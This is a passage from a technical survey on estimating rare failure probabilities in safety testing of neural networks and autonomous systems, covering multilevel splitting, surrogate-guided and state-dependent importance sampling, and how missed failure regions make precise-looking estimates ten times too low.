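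The estimates matched direct sampling wherever the changes were large enough for direct sampling to produce failures. For smaller changes, the check was whether the estimate settled as the chains got longer. Acceptable accuracy took about 250 steps on the digits and more on the photographs, which have four times as many input dimensions.

Webb and colleagues also tracked a digit classifier's failure probability while a training method made the classifier robust to pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure probability fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it started to rise after about 20 passes through the training data.

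### Why short chains give estimates that are too low

In theory, keeping a larger fraction of the samples reduces the variance. With ρ = 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the toy system's idealized error falls from 20% to 12%, though it takes 14 rounds of moves instead of 4. In practice, Webb and colleagues found that setting ρ to 0.25 or 0.5 biased the estimates for rare violations and made chain length matter much more than at 0.1. Each extra round of imperfect chains can distort the result further.

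The theorem that adaptive splitting is unbiased assumes that every batch consists of perfect draws from the restricted distribution. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) also analyzes an idealized setting. In practice, the chains that generate the draws start from copies of earlier samples and run for a limited time, so the draws are only approximate.

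*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* reports large underestimates from Webb and colleagues' program. On a digit classifier whose failure probability was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, the program's estimates were far too low with short chains and reached the right level only with 500 or more steps. On an ImageNet classifier with a failure probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, it returned zero at every setting tried. The comparison used at most 1,024 samples, whereas Webb and colleagues used 10,000 in most of their own experiments. The reference values also came from a long run of the competing method, although on the digits all the methods converged to the same value as the chains grew longer.

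These results are consistent with splitting being unbiased for any chain length when the thresholds are fixed in advance. In the toy system with no chain steps, for example, the estimate is above zero only in the 3.4% of campaigns whose first 1,000 draws include a real failure. Those campaigns overestimate P by enough that the average over all campaigns is exactly P, but almost every tester would get zero and conclude that the system never fails.

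Longer chains make the typical result closer to the average. A tester can check for the problem by repeating the estimate with chains twice as long. If the estimate rises, the original chains were too short. Close agreement between repeated runs is not enough to rule out the problem, as with the cross-entropy method.

### A driver-assistance system in simulation

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI. They ran OpenPilot in the CARLA driving simulator on a kilometer of highway with five other vehicles, and varied the weather, the starting positions and the behavior of the other drivers. A run failed if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so some very near misses also counted as failures.

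The failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 simulations. At 20 meters per second for 10 seconds, a simulation covers 200 meters, so this is about one dangerous event every 1,250 miles. The reference value came from 160,000 direct runs, which would contain only about 16 failures, so its own error is about 25%. The simulated car lacked the radar that most OpenPilot vehicles use, and the simulation did not model the system that disengages when the driver stops paying attention.

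Norden and colleagues compared splitting, starting with 450 samples, to direct sampling with the same total number of runs. At the 0.1-second limit, splitting's variance was up to ten times lower. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, direct sampling was more precise.

They report a larger saving, two orders of magnitude, from combining splitting with importance sampling. They trained a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a normal distribution into a more complicated one with a computable density, on the failures that splitting found. They then used the flow as the proposal for importance sampling. The saving accounts for the splitting runs, but the flow learns only from failures that splitting reached.

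The failures fell into four groups, which differed in weather and in the relative speeds of the vehicles. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the vision network correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that uncertainty and accelerated into the car. Testing either component alone would not have exposed this failure.

### Smooth barriers and gradients

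The chain step described above proposes moves blindly and discards those that cross the threshold. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard threshold with a penalty that rises smoothly with the margin. At each stage the samples follow a density proportional to

p(x) · exp( −β · max(g(x), 0) )

At β = 0 the chain samples from the operational distribution, and as β grows its target approaches the operational distribution restricted to failures. Because the penalty is smooth, its slope can guide the chain. The method uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats a sample as a moving particle that the slope accelerates toward lower margins.

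The factors in the product are now ratios between the total masses of successive densities. Bridge sampling estimates each ratio from the batches on both sides of it, and its error is small when the two distributions overlap well. To improve the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a normalizing flow at each stage that maps the samples to a distribution close to the standard normal. The chains also move more easily in the transformed space. With K stages, the flows add only 2KN simulator runs to the N(1 + KT) that the method would otherwise use.

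The table gives each method's typical error, relative to the true failure probability, over ten trials. For each problem, every method used the same number of simulator queries, between 50,000 and 100,000.

| System (number of inputs) | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Splitting | Smooth barrier | Smooth barrier and flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy function (2) | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
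| MountainCar (2) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 (100) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 (100) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing car, policy 1 (24) | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing car, policy 2 (24) | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Splitting works well on the rockets, where the 100 inputs describe gusts of wind during a landing, so a large number of inputs does not by itself make it perform badly. It does worse than direct sampling on MountainCar, a standard control problem with two inputs, because the failure region is thin and sharply curved and the chains hardly move within it. Formal verification had proved the MountainCar controller safe for every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest, but a slight random starting velocity caused failures.

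The two racing policies steer from camera images. Their average scores are almost the same, 903 and 899, but the first gets a very low score about 2.6 times as often. The true failure rates are only approximate, because they come from two million direct runs that produced about 50 and 19 failures. Plain splitting barely improved on direct sampling here. The simulator provides no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues used the gradients of a statistical model fitted to previous runs.

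Computing a neural network's gradients takes little compute. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* uses them to take Hamiltonian steps with the same kind of smooth barrier, and needed about 10 steps per stage on the digit classifier where plain splitting needed 500. On a linear problem, the advantage over black-box chains was small at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and vanished with a larger budget, but it was large at 10⁻¹². The method does not apply to random forests or other models without gradients.

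### Testing against a limit with two samples

Checking only whether P is below a limit can take far fewer samples. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, use a variant that discards only the sample with the largest margin in each round and replaces it with a moved copy of another. With N samples, each round multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N.

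In the idealized case, the number of rounds needed to reach failure follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/P). The tester can therefore choose a number of rounds m so that a network whose failure probability exceeds the limit p_c has at most, say, a 1% chance of completing them without a failure. For p_c = 10⁻¹⁰ and N = 2 samples, m is 64. With about 50 chain steps per round, the test takes about 3,200 network evaluations. Tit and colleagues report that this is four orders of magnitude fewer than Webb and colleagues' method needs at its typical settings.

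The test estimates P very imprecisely. The idealized squared relative error of this variant is P^(−1/N) − 1, so for the toy system with two samples the standard error would be about 13 times P. The 1% guarantee also holds only for long chains. If the chains move badly, the samples approach the frontier too slowly, and the test runs out of rounds before reaching a failure and certifies a network it should reject.

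### Where splitting breaks

The most common problem is that chains do not move freely. In the toy system's last rounds, a copy in region A cannot cross to region B, because with s = 0.5 a copy at x₂ = 0 would need a random draw of more than 10 standard deviations. The balance between the regions therefore depends on how many survivors happened to be near each one in the early rounds, when the allowed set was still wide enough to cross. Only 26 of the first 100 survivors are near B, so B's share varies considerably between campaigns.

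The same difficulty arises in quantum error correction. *Fail fast* (2025) uses a related method that links the failure probabilities at successive physical error rates. It warns that the chains may have trouble converging for codes that store many logical qubits, and modifies the method to start from several seeds. Starting from several known failures also helps in safety testing, but only for regions that an earlier search has found.

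A margin that is flat over many inputs stalls splitting, as it does the cross-entropy method. A simulator creates such a plateau if it reports every time to collision above ten seconds as ten seconds. If the toy system's margin were capped at 1, only one input in 630 would fall below the plateau. The algorithm above would set γ to 1 and every input would pass, so the running estimate would stay at 1 and P_min would not stop the loop. The version that Norden and colleagues used keeps only inputs strictly below the threshold, so it would typically have one or two survivors to continue from, and in 21% of campaigns it would have none. The remedy is a more informative score. For a classifier, the difference between the raw scores of two classes works much better than a record of whether the answer was right.

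A smooth margin can also draw the samples toward a less likely failure region, as it can a fitted proposal. Suppose the toy system's score fell steadily as x₂ approached 4.5 but did not respond to x₁ until x₁ reached 4. The samples would then move toward region B, and most campaigns would never reach region A. Their estimates would agree closely at about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true failure probability. Longer chains would help little, because the path from B to A runs through inputs that are very unlikely in operation. A direct sampling campaign of 100,000 runs would be too small for a precise estimate, but it would have about a 96% chance of finding a failure in region A, which would expose the error.

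## Learned failure predictors and systems that act over time

The cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting need a margin that shrinks as a run gets closer to failure. Some tests report only pass or fail, and some systems can pass on an input once and fail on it another time. In such cases, a tester can train a model on past results to predict how likely each input is to fail. The tester uses these predictions to choose which inputs to run, but still estimates the failure rate from the outcomes of those runs.

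### Learning from weaker agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. An input x is the starting condition of an episode. The rest of the episode is partly random, so the agent fails on x with probability f\*(x). The overall failure probability P is the average of f\* over the operational distribution.

A run on x contributes the importance weight p(x)/q(x) if it fails and zero otherwise. The mean square of that contribution is

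∫ p(x)² f\*(x) / q(x) dx

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't be smaller than ( ∫ p(x) √f\*(x) dx )². It reaches that minimum when

q(x) is proportional to p(x) √f\*(x)

Cao and Choe's version of the cross-entropy method uses the same square root. Even a perfect predictor leaves some variance, because the outcome of an episode is partly random. Suppose one input in 10,000 is dangerous, and the agent fails in 1% of runs on dangerous inputs and never on other inputs, so P is 10⁻⁶. The best proposal draws only dangerous inputs and needs 9,900 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 100 million for direct sampling.

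In practice the tester has only an approximation f. The procedure is:

- draw x from the operational distribution and keep it with probability √f(x);
- run the agent on the inputs kept, and count each failure as 1/√f(x);
- multiply the average count by the average of √f(x) over a very large number of operational draws.

Only the second step uses simulator time. As with any proposal, the estimate is unbiased if f is above zero wherever the agent can fail, and a poor f only increases the variance.

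Training f is difficult because good agents rarely fail. One agent that Uesato and colleagues tested had trained for about 300,000 episodes and failed once in 110,000. They therefore trained f on failures that earlier, weaker versions of the same agent had already produced during training, with the version and the amount of exploration noise as extra inputs.

The approach works best if f\* is a product g(x)·h(θ), where g(x) describes how dangerous input x is and θ is the version of the agent. Weak versions fail often enough to provide data for learning g. The factor h is hard to learn for the final version, but an error in h only multiplies f by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking of the inputs or the proposal.

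Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated race car on tracks described by 12 numbers and failed if it hit a wall. The other had to keep a simulated humanoid standing from a random initial pose and failed if the head dropped below 0.7 meters. To find one failure, they drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeated this until the agent failed.

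| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, direct sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate P within a factor of 3, direct sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate P within a factor of 3, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The search figures are medians over five agents. The estimates had to fall within a factor of 3 in 95% of repetitions. On the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, and training the predictor took another 70 minutes.

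The predictor reduced the humanoid search about 3,100-fold but the estimation only 34-fold. A search can stop at the first failing pose, whereas an estimate must account for every kind of failure in proportion to its probability. The accuracy target for the estimate was also loose. Direct sampling would need about 11 million humanoid episodes to reach a relative error of 10%.

The predictor also helped choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. Direct sampling found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen with the predictor's help failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by direct sampling. Choosing the last version by default would have been risky, because the failure rate did not fall steadily during training.

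### Whether weak agents fail in the same way

The savings depend on the final agent failing on the same kinds of input as its predecessors. Uesato and colleagues argue that their results support this assumption, because their estimates agreed with reference values from 5 million direct episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid. If the proposal had badly undersampled some failures, those failures would have had huge weights and the estimates would have scattered.

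This evidence is weaker than it looks. An estimate can omit up to two-thirds of the failure probability and still be within a factor of 3 of the truth. And a huge weight appears only if the tester draws one of the neglected failures.

In the toy system, suppose the earlier versions failed whenever x₂ ≥ 3 but never because of x₁. The predictor might then give f = 1 where x₂ ≥ 3 and f = 10⁻⁶ elsewhere. A campaign of 10,000 runs would find about 14 failures in region B. In 87% of campaigns, the tester would find no failures in region A and would report about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the true value. In the other 13%, a single failure in region A would push the estimate to about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, seven times too high. The estimates average to the true value over all campaigns, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

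Uesato and colleagues took some precautions against this. Their humanoid predictor compares a pose with its 32 nearest training examples and moves toward a failure probability of one half when none of them is close, so the proposal keeps sampling unfamiliar poses. They also suggest running direct sampling in parallel, which at most doubles the number of runs. Direct sampling protects against neglected failures only if they are common enough for it to find.

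They did not compare their method with the cross-entropy method or splitting because, they argued, a pass-or-fail signal doesn't indicate how close an episode came to failure. But a fall in the humanoid task depends on the height of the head, so the lowest head height during an episode could have provided that measure. Their experiments therefore don't show how much of the gain required a learned predictor.

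### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues train their predictor on tests of the system itself and choose each test to improve the predictor. The predictor is a surrogate model, which stands in for the system and takes less compute to run. They use a Gaussian process, which predicts a failure probability f̂(x) for every input x, along with an uncertainty σ̂(x) that grows with distance from the inputs already tested.

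Each round adds three tests:

- To explore, the algorithm picks the input with the largest σ̂(x), favoring inputs that are likely in operation. This preference fades over the rounds, so the tests eventually cover the whole input space.
- To refine the boundary, it picks the input with the largest f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) plus a small bonus for uncertainty, with the same fading preference. The product is largest where f̂ is one half, the surrogate's estimate of the behavioral frontier.
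- To sample failures, it draws an input from the operational distribution restricted to the region where the surrogate predicts failure, treating doubtful inputs as failures.

Moss and colleagues compared the rules on a problem with two square failure regions and a budget of 90 runs. Refining the boundary alone gave an error of 94%, because without exploration the tests can concentrate on a single region. Exploration alone gave 4.4%, and all three rules together gave 3.6%. With 999 runs on the same problem, the full method had an error of 0.7%, while surrogates trained on evenly spread or random inputs had errors of 17% to 27%.

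For a system that always gives the same result on the same input, Moss and colleagues compute the final estimate from the surrogate, without running the system again. They evaluate the surrogate on a grid of 500 × 500 points, add up p(x) over the points where it predicts failure, and divide by the sum of p(x) over the whole grid. This takes very little compute but, like trusting a classifier's labels, it gives the failure probability of the surrogate rather than of the system. For systems with random outcomes, they weight the real test results instead.

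The main application was a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during an aircraft's final approach. A flight simulator rendered the images from two inputs, the angle of the glide slope and the distance to the runway. The angle was normally distributed around 3 degrees, and short distances were more likely than long ones. An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

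In 999 runs the algorithm found 571 failures, where direct sampling would have found about 6. The estimated failure probability settled at 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one image in 170, after just over 400 runs. By then new tests had stopped moving the surrogate's boundary, but the boundary could still be wrong. Direct sampling could have checked the estimate to within 10% with about 17,000 images, but Moss and colleagues report no such check.

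The estimate also covers only those two inputs. Moss and colleagues list roll angle, time of day, weather and the choice of airport as inputs to add later. A grid with 500 values for each of five inputs would have about 3 × 10¹³ points, too many to be practical. They say the work is supplementing the Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

### Correcting the surrogate with real runs

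Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, split the failure probability into two parts:

P = (probability that the surrogate predicts failure) + (average difference between the real outcome and the prediction)

A system's failure rate equals the failure rate that a surrogate predicts plus the average difference between the real outcome and the surrogate's prediction. The difference is 1 for a failure that the surrogate misses, −1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. Millions of surrogate evaluations, which take little compute, give the first term. The second term requires real runs, but the difference varies little if the surrogate is accurate.

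They fit a Gaussian process to the margin as a surrogate, use it to calculate the probability π(x) that x fails, and build a proposal proportional to p(x)·π(x)^0.97. The exponent slightly below 1 limits the damage when the surrogate wrongly rules out a failure. A share of the draws comes directly from the operational distribution, and this share shrinks slowly enough that the draws would reach every region in an unlimited campaign. Every run is used both to train the surrogate and to estimate P.

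The tests used two standard mathematical functions and two engineering formulas, with two to five inputs each. For a rotating shaft with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, the estimate came close to the reference value in fewer than 100 runs. Direct sampling would need about 21 million runs for a relative error of 10%. All four margins come from simple formulas, and none of the systems is learned.

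However, the correction is doubtful. A Gaussian process fitted without a noise term reproduces the margin exactly at its training inputs, so its predictions always match the outcomes there. Renganathan and Booth compute the correction from the runs that trained the surrogate, so by their formula it is zero unless the latest batch of five runs has not yet been included in the fit. The good results must then come almost entirely from the surrogate's accuracy, as in Bayesian safety validation.

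Their proof that the estimate is unbiased also treats the proposals as fixed in advance, although each one depends on earlier results. A tester can avoid both problems by fixing the surrogate and the proposal, then drawing a fresh batch of real runs and computing the correction from that batch alone.

### The ideal proposal at each step

Cars and aircraft act many times in one run, and a failure may build up from small disturbances. A run with 200 steps and six disturbances per step has 1,200 input numbers, far too many for a Gaussian process or a single normal proposal. A proposal for each step covers only six numbers and can depend on what has happened so far.

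For the rest of this discussion of single steps, x is the disturbance at one step, s is the state before it and s′ the state after it. Let P_fail(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure if it continues as it would in operation. It is 1 in a failure state and 0 once a run has ended safely. If all the randomness is in x, averaging over the next disturbance gives

P_fail(s) = Σₓ p(x | s) P_fail(s′)

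An ideal proposal produces disturbances as they occur in runs that end in failure. By Bayes' rule, their probability is

q\*(x | s) = p(x | s) · P_fail(s′) / P_fail(s)

These probabilities add up to 1 by the previous equation. A step's weight is p/q\* = P_fail(s)/P_fail(s′), and a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving P_fail at the start divided by P_fail at the end. The run ends in a failure state, where P_fail is 1, so its weight is the failure probability from the starting state. With a fixed start, every run fails and has weight P, as with the ideal proposal for whole inputs.

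For example, in region A of the toy system, let x₁ be the sum of 16 standard normal errors, divided by 4. The system fails if the sum reaches 16. The ideal proposal raises each error by about 1.06 on average, by more when the sum so far is below the pace needed to reach 16 and by less when it is above. Raising every error by 1, regardless of the state, is the same as using the proposal centered at (4, 0), which needs 451 runs.

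A constant shift works well there because all the failures lie on one side. If the system also failed at a sum of −16, a constant upward shift would almost never reach that second region. A proposal that depends on the state can push upward when the sum is positive and downward when it is negative.

Nobody knows P_fail for a real system, so testers have to estimate it, and the errors multiply across steps. If the weight at each of 200 steps is off by an independent random factor of about 5%, reaching a relative error of 10% takes about 65 runs. If the factor is 20%, it takes about 300,000 runs. The formula also requires testers to know which state each candidate disturbance leads to, so they need either a model of a single simulator step or a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

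### Proposals that depend on the state

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, learn q(x | s) directly, without estimating P_fail. A neural network takes the current state and returns the mean and covariance of a normal distribution, from which they draw the next disturbance. The system and simulator behave the same way under p and q, so their terms cancel and the weight is the product of p(x | s)/q(x | s) over the steps.

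One approach trains a network to imitate failing runs, with the same objective as the cross-entropy method. Fitting to weighted samples becomes unreliable over long runs, so this approach keeps a population of runs and updates it by Markov chains. In each round, it draws a new run from the network for each run in the population, and the new run replaces the old with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. The weights include a smooth score that gives near misses partial credit. The network is then refitted to the population. Every run drawn also goes into the final estimate, weighted according to the version of the network that produced it. The number of rounds is fixed in advance, so chance does not determine when the method stops.

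They compared the method with three others on four simulated problems. The table gives the average error relative to the reference value, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| Problem (steps × disturbances per step) | Failure probability | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy, same proposal in every state | Earlier reinforcement-learning proposal | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
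| Inverted pendulum (20 × 1) | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car and pedestrian at a crosswalk (100 × 5) | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (40 × 1) | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance (200 × 6) | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The pendulum can fall to either side. The cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way, and its estimates over ten trials averaged 54% too low, with a spread of only 5 percentage points. The state-dependent proposal pushed the pendulum the way it was already leaning and found failures on both sides. For the F-16, it increased the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller was due to pull up, which delayed the maneuver.

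The reference values come from 10 million direct runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced about 196 failures, which gives an uncertainty of 7%, so the comparison can't distinguish a 6% error from a smaller one. The systems are also simpler than many that need testing. A fixed rule controls the pendulum, and the aircraft problem assumes perfect perception of the other plane.

### Path sampling from a learned failure

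*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025), a workshop paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, avoids importance weights altogether. It abandons an earlier method that used a reinforcement-learning policy as the proposal, because that method's weights could vary so much that the estimated probability fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

Adaptive stress testing trains an adversary to cause the most likely failure it can. The resulting disturbance sequence can then serve as the starting point of a Markov chain that moves among failing sequences. Starting from a likely failure avoids most of the long initial phase in which such chains produce unrepresentative samples. But even a representative sample of failing sequences does not show how rare they are.

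To obtain the rate, Lipkis and Agogino borrow path sampling from computational physics. Let x now be a whole disturbance sequence and d(x) the smallest distance to failure during the run, which is zero if the run fails. Consider the densities proportional to

p(x) · exp( −λ d(x) )

These have the same kind of smooth barrier that Sinha and colleagues use, and their total mass falls from 1 at λ = 0 to P as λ grows. The slope of the logarithm of the total mass is minus the average of d under the density at that λ. Adding up the slopes gives

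ln P = − ∫ E_λ[ d(x) ] dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity

Lipkis and Agogino write the same integral with a variable that runs from 0 to 1. They draw values of this variable at random, run a chain at each, and average the results.

Estimating ln P works well for tiny probabilities, because an error of 0.1 in the logarithm is an error of about 10% in P whether P is 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹². In the experiments, the estimate of ln P was slightly too high, by an amount that shrank with more samples. Converting back to P adds a further upward bias. If the estimate of ln P is normally distributed around the true value with a standard error of 1, the estimate of P is 65% too high on average.

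The tests covered two simple problems, and longer sequences would need a different chain step. The algorithm's step proposes moves by adding a full draw from the operational distribution to the current sequence. With 120 standard normal inputs, the chain would accept fewer than one such move in a million, so it would hardly leave its starting point.

### A commercial truck in simulation

Most of these methods have been demonstrated on simple controllers, but Warner, Eddy and colleagues (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026) tested two search methods on the planning software of an autonomous truck from Torc Robotics. In a simulated highway scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The errors followed a normal distribution that widened with distance.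 The researchers chose this distribution as an upper limit on the errors of a sensor that meets its requirements, not as a model of measured noise.

The two methods were adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The second uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Warner and colleagues trained it on 500 ordinary error sequences, generated 500 new ones, and trained it again on the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together. The procedure resembles the cross-entropy method, but with a diffusion model in place of a normal distribution.

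| Method | Runs | Runs ending in collision | Average log-likelihood of the errors in colliding runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 2,000 | 0 | none |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Delecki and colleagues used the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic, to control the car in their crosswalk problem. The car collided in 40.1% of direct runs. The commercial planner is a harder test.

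Adaptive stress testing found many collisions, but they were unlikely and similar to one another. The diffusion model found only nine, but their error sequences were about as likely as those in ordinary runs. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. They also condensed 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing into three typical error patterns. Replaying these patterns caused a collision in every scenario they tried, so engineers can use them as a compact test after a repair.

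Neither the diffusion model nor adaptive stress testing estimates a collision rate. Direct sampling found no collision in 2,000 runs, so, given the assumed errors, the zero-failure bound puts the rate in this scenario below 0.15% at 95% confidence. The 3.1% from the diffusion model is about 20 times that limit. While tuning adaptive stress testing, Warner and colleagues saw the share of runs ending in collision vary from 3% to 100% as they changed settings such as the learning rate and batch size, although the truck and the assumed errors stayed the same.

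To estimate how often the system fails from these searches, a tester would need a weight for every colliding run. The policy from adaptive stress testing has a density that the tester could use, but it concentrates on a few unlikely patterns, so the weights would probably be as unstable as those in the method that Lipkis and Agogino abandoned. A diffusion model doesn't directly give the density of the sequences it generates, so calculating the weights would take further computation. The model would also have to generate every kind of collision that has a substantial probability in operation, and nine examples are too few to show that it does.

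## Failure regions the sampler never finds

A proposal that leaves out a failure region produces an estimate that is too low and can still look precise. In the toy system, suppose a search has found only region B, and the tester centers a unit-variance normal proposal on its most likely failure, (0, 4.5). The weight of an input is then

w(x) = exp(10.125 − 4.5 x₂)

About half the draws fail, and nearly all of those failures are in region B. After 509 runs, the tester typically reports a failure probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 10%. The true value is about ten times higher, 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, because the estimate misses region A, which holds nine tenths of the failure probability.

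### Why an unbiased estimate can be ten times too low

The proposal's density is positive everywhere, so the estimate is unbiased. But the proposal draws x₁ from its operational distribution, so only about one draw in 31,600 lands in region A, and 98.4% of campaigns have no draws there. The few draws that do land there usually have x₂ near 4.5 and a weight of about 1/25,000, so they don't stand out from the failures in region B. In operation, failures in region A have x₂ near 0, where the weight is about 25,000.

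Half of region A's probability lies at x₂ ≤ 0. The proposal produces a failure there once in about 9 billion runs, so about one campaign in 18 million contains one. The average estimate in those campaigns is about 290, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They therefore add 290 / 18 million, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, to the average over all campaigns, which is half of region A's probability. That average is correct, but almost every campaign gives an estimate ten times too low.

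| | Typically computed from the 509 runs | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Standard error of the estimate | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.2 |
| Runs needed for 10% relative error | about 500 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |

The tester calculates the standard error from the spread of the contributions in the sample, which lacks the enormous contributions that make the true spread so large. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either, because it comes to about 84, the same as for a system without region A. Repeating the campaign doesn't help much, since there is still an 85% chance that no draw in ten campaigns lands in region A.

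*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for one standard normal input. The system fails if x ≥ γ or x ≤ −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the tester centers the proposal at γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but if the number of runs grows only polynomially, the estimate approaches the probability of the first region alone. The longer version, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, adds that the squared relative error computed from the sample grows only in proportion to γ. If k is below 1, the missed region is more likely than the first, as in the toy system. If k is above 3, the missed region is so improbable that even its huge weights hardly affect the variance.

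The same error appears in experiments where an algorithm fits the proposal. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief and colleagues tested a problem with two inputs and probabilities as low as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low, mostly with a computed relative error below 5%. Multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A mixture of two normal distributions, which matched the number of important regions, did well. They also tested a system with five inputs that fails everywhere outside a ball. Even mixtures of 25 to 75 components gave estimates that were too low, with small computed errors, although adding components reduced the underestimate.

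### When a missed region does not matter

Some missed regions are harmless. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* argues that the usual standard for a good proposal, a small relative error, is too strict about them. Suppose a system has one standard normal input x and fails if x ≥ 4 or x ≤ −8, and the tester centers the proposal at 4. The region x ≤ −8 holds about two parts in 100 billion of the failure probability, but the possibility of drawing from it raises the variance so much that the tester would need 28 trillion runs to meet the relative-error standard. In practice, 451 runs give the right answer to within about 10%, because that many runs will almost certainly never draw from that region.

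The standard is too strict because it relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees that large errors are unlikely when the variance is small. Large errors can also be unlikely when the variance is huge. The paper therefore proposes probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to fall within a chosen fraction of the true value with high probability. The number of runs may grow as failures become rarer, but more slowly than exponentially. Under common assumptions about how the probability shrinks, a proposal centered on only the most likely failures meets this criterion.

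Two of the paper's experiments show how little the other dominating points can matter:

- The first estimated the chance that a sum of ten random steps crosses a limit along the way, using 10,000 samples. With one dominating point the estimate was 9.15 × 10⁻⁸, and with all ten it was 9.23 × 10⁻⁸, with a confidence interval twice as wide.
- The second added noise to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit and estimated how often a network with two layers of 20 neurons misread it. Finding the first 100 dominating points took a week, and the search was not finished. Estimates with 1 to 41 points were nearly the same, and they agreed with ten million direct draws wherever direct sampling produced failures.

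In the first experiment, sequences that cross the limit at one step lie close to sequences that cross it at the next, so a proposal centered on one group also reaches many of the others. Regions A and B of the toy system are not close, and a proposal centered on region A misses about 10% of the total failure probability. That share shrinks as failures become rarer. If both limits were raised by half, to 6 and 6.75, region B would hold less than 1% of the total.

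This argument doesn't help the tester who found only region B. The theorem allows the sampler to miss every region except the most likely one, and the tester has no proof that B is that region. The paper recommends the criterion as a complement to the older ones, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible, and warns that the estimate may be too low.

### Mixing in direct samples

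A standard precaution is to draw a share λ of the test inputs from the operational distribution and the rest from the proposal. The mixture density q(x) is then at least λp(x), so the weight p(x)/q(x) can't exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, whereas the weights in the example above are unbounded.

Because of the cap, the mean square contribution of a draw, which is the operational average of 1{g(x) ≤ 0} w(x), is at most P/λ. A tester who draws a tenth of the samples directly from the operational distribution therefore needs at most about ten times as many runs as with direct sampling alone, however bad the rest of the proposal is.

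But the cap doesn't help the sampler find region A any sooner. About 51 of the 509 runs are now direct, and the chance that any of them lands in region A is 0.16%. A direct draw lands there about once in 316,000 runs of the mixture. Reaching a true relative error of 10% takes about 25 million runs, nearly nine times as many as direct sampling alone, because nine tenths of the runs go to region B.

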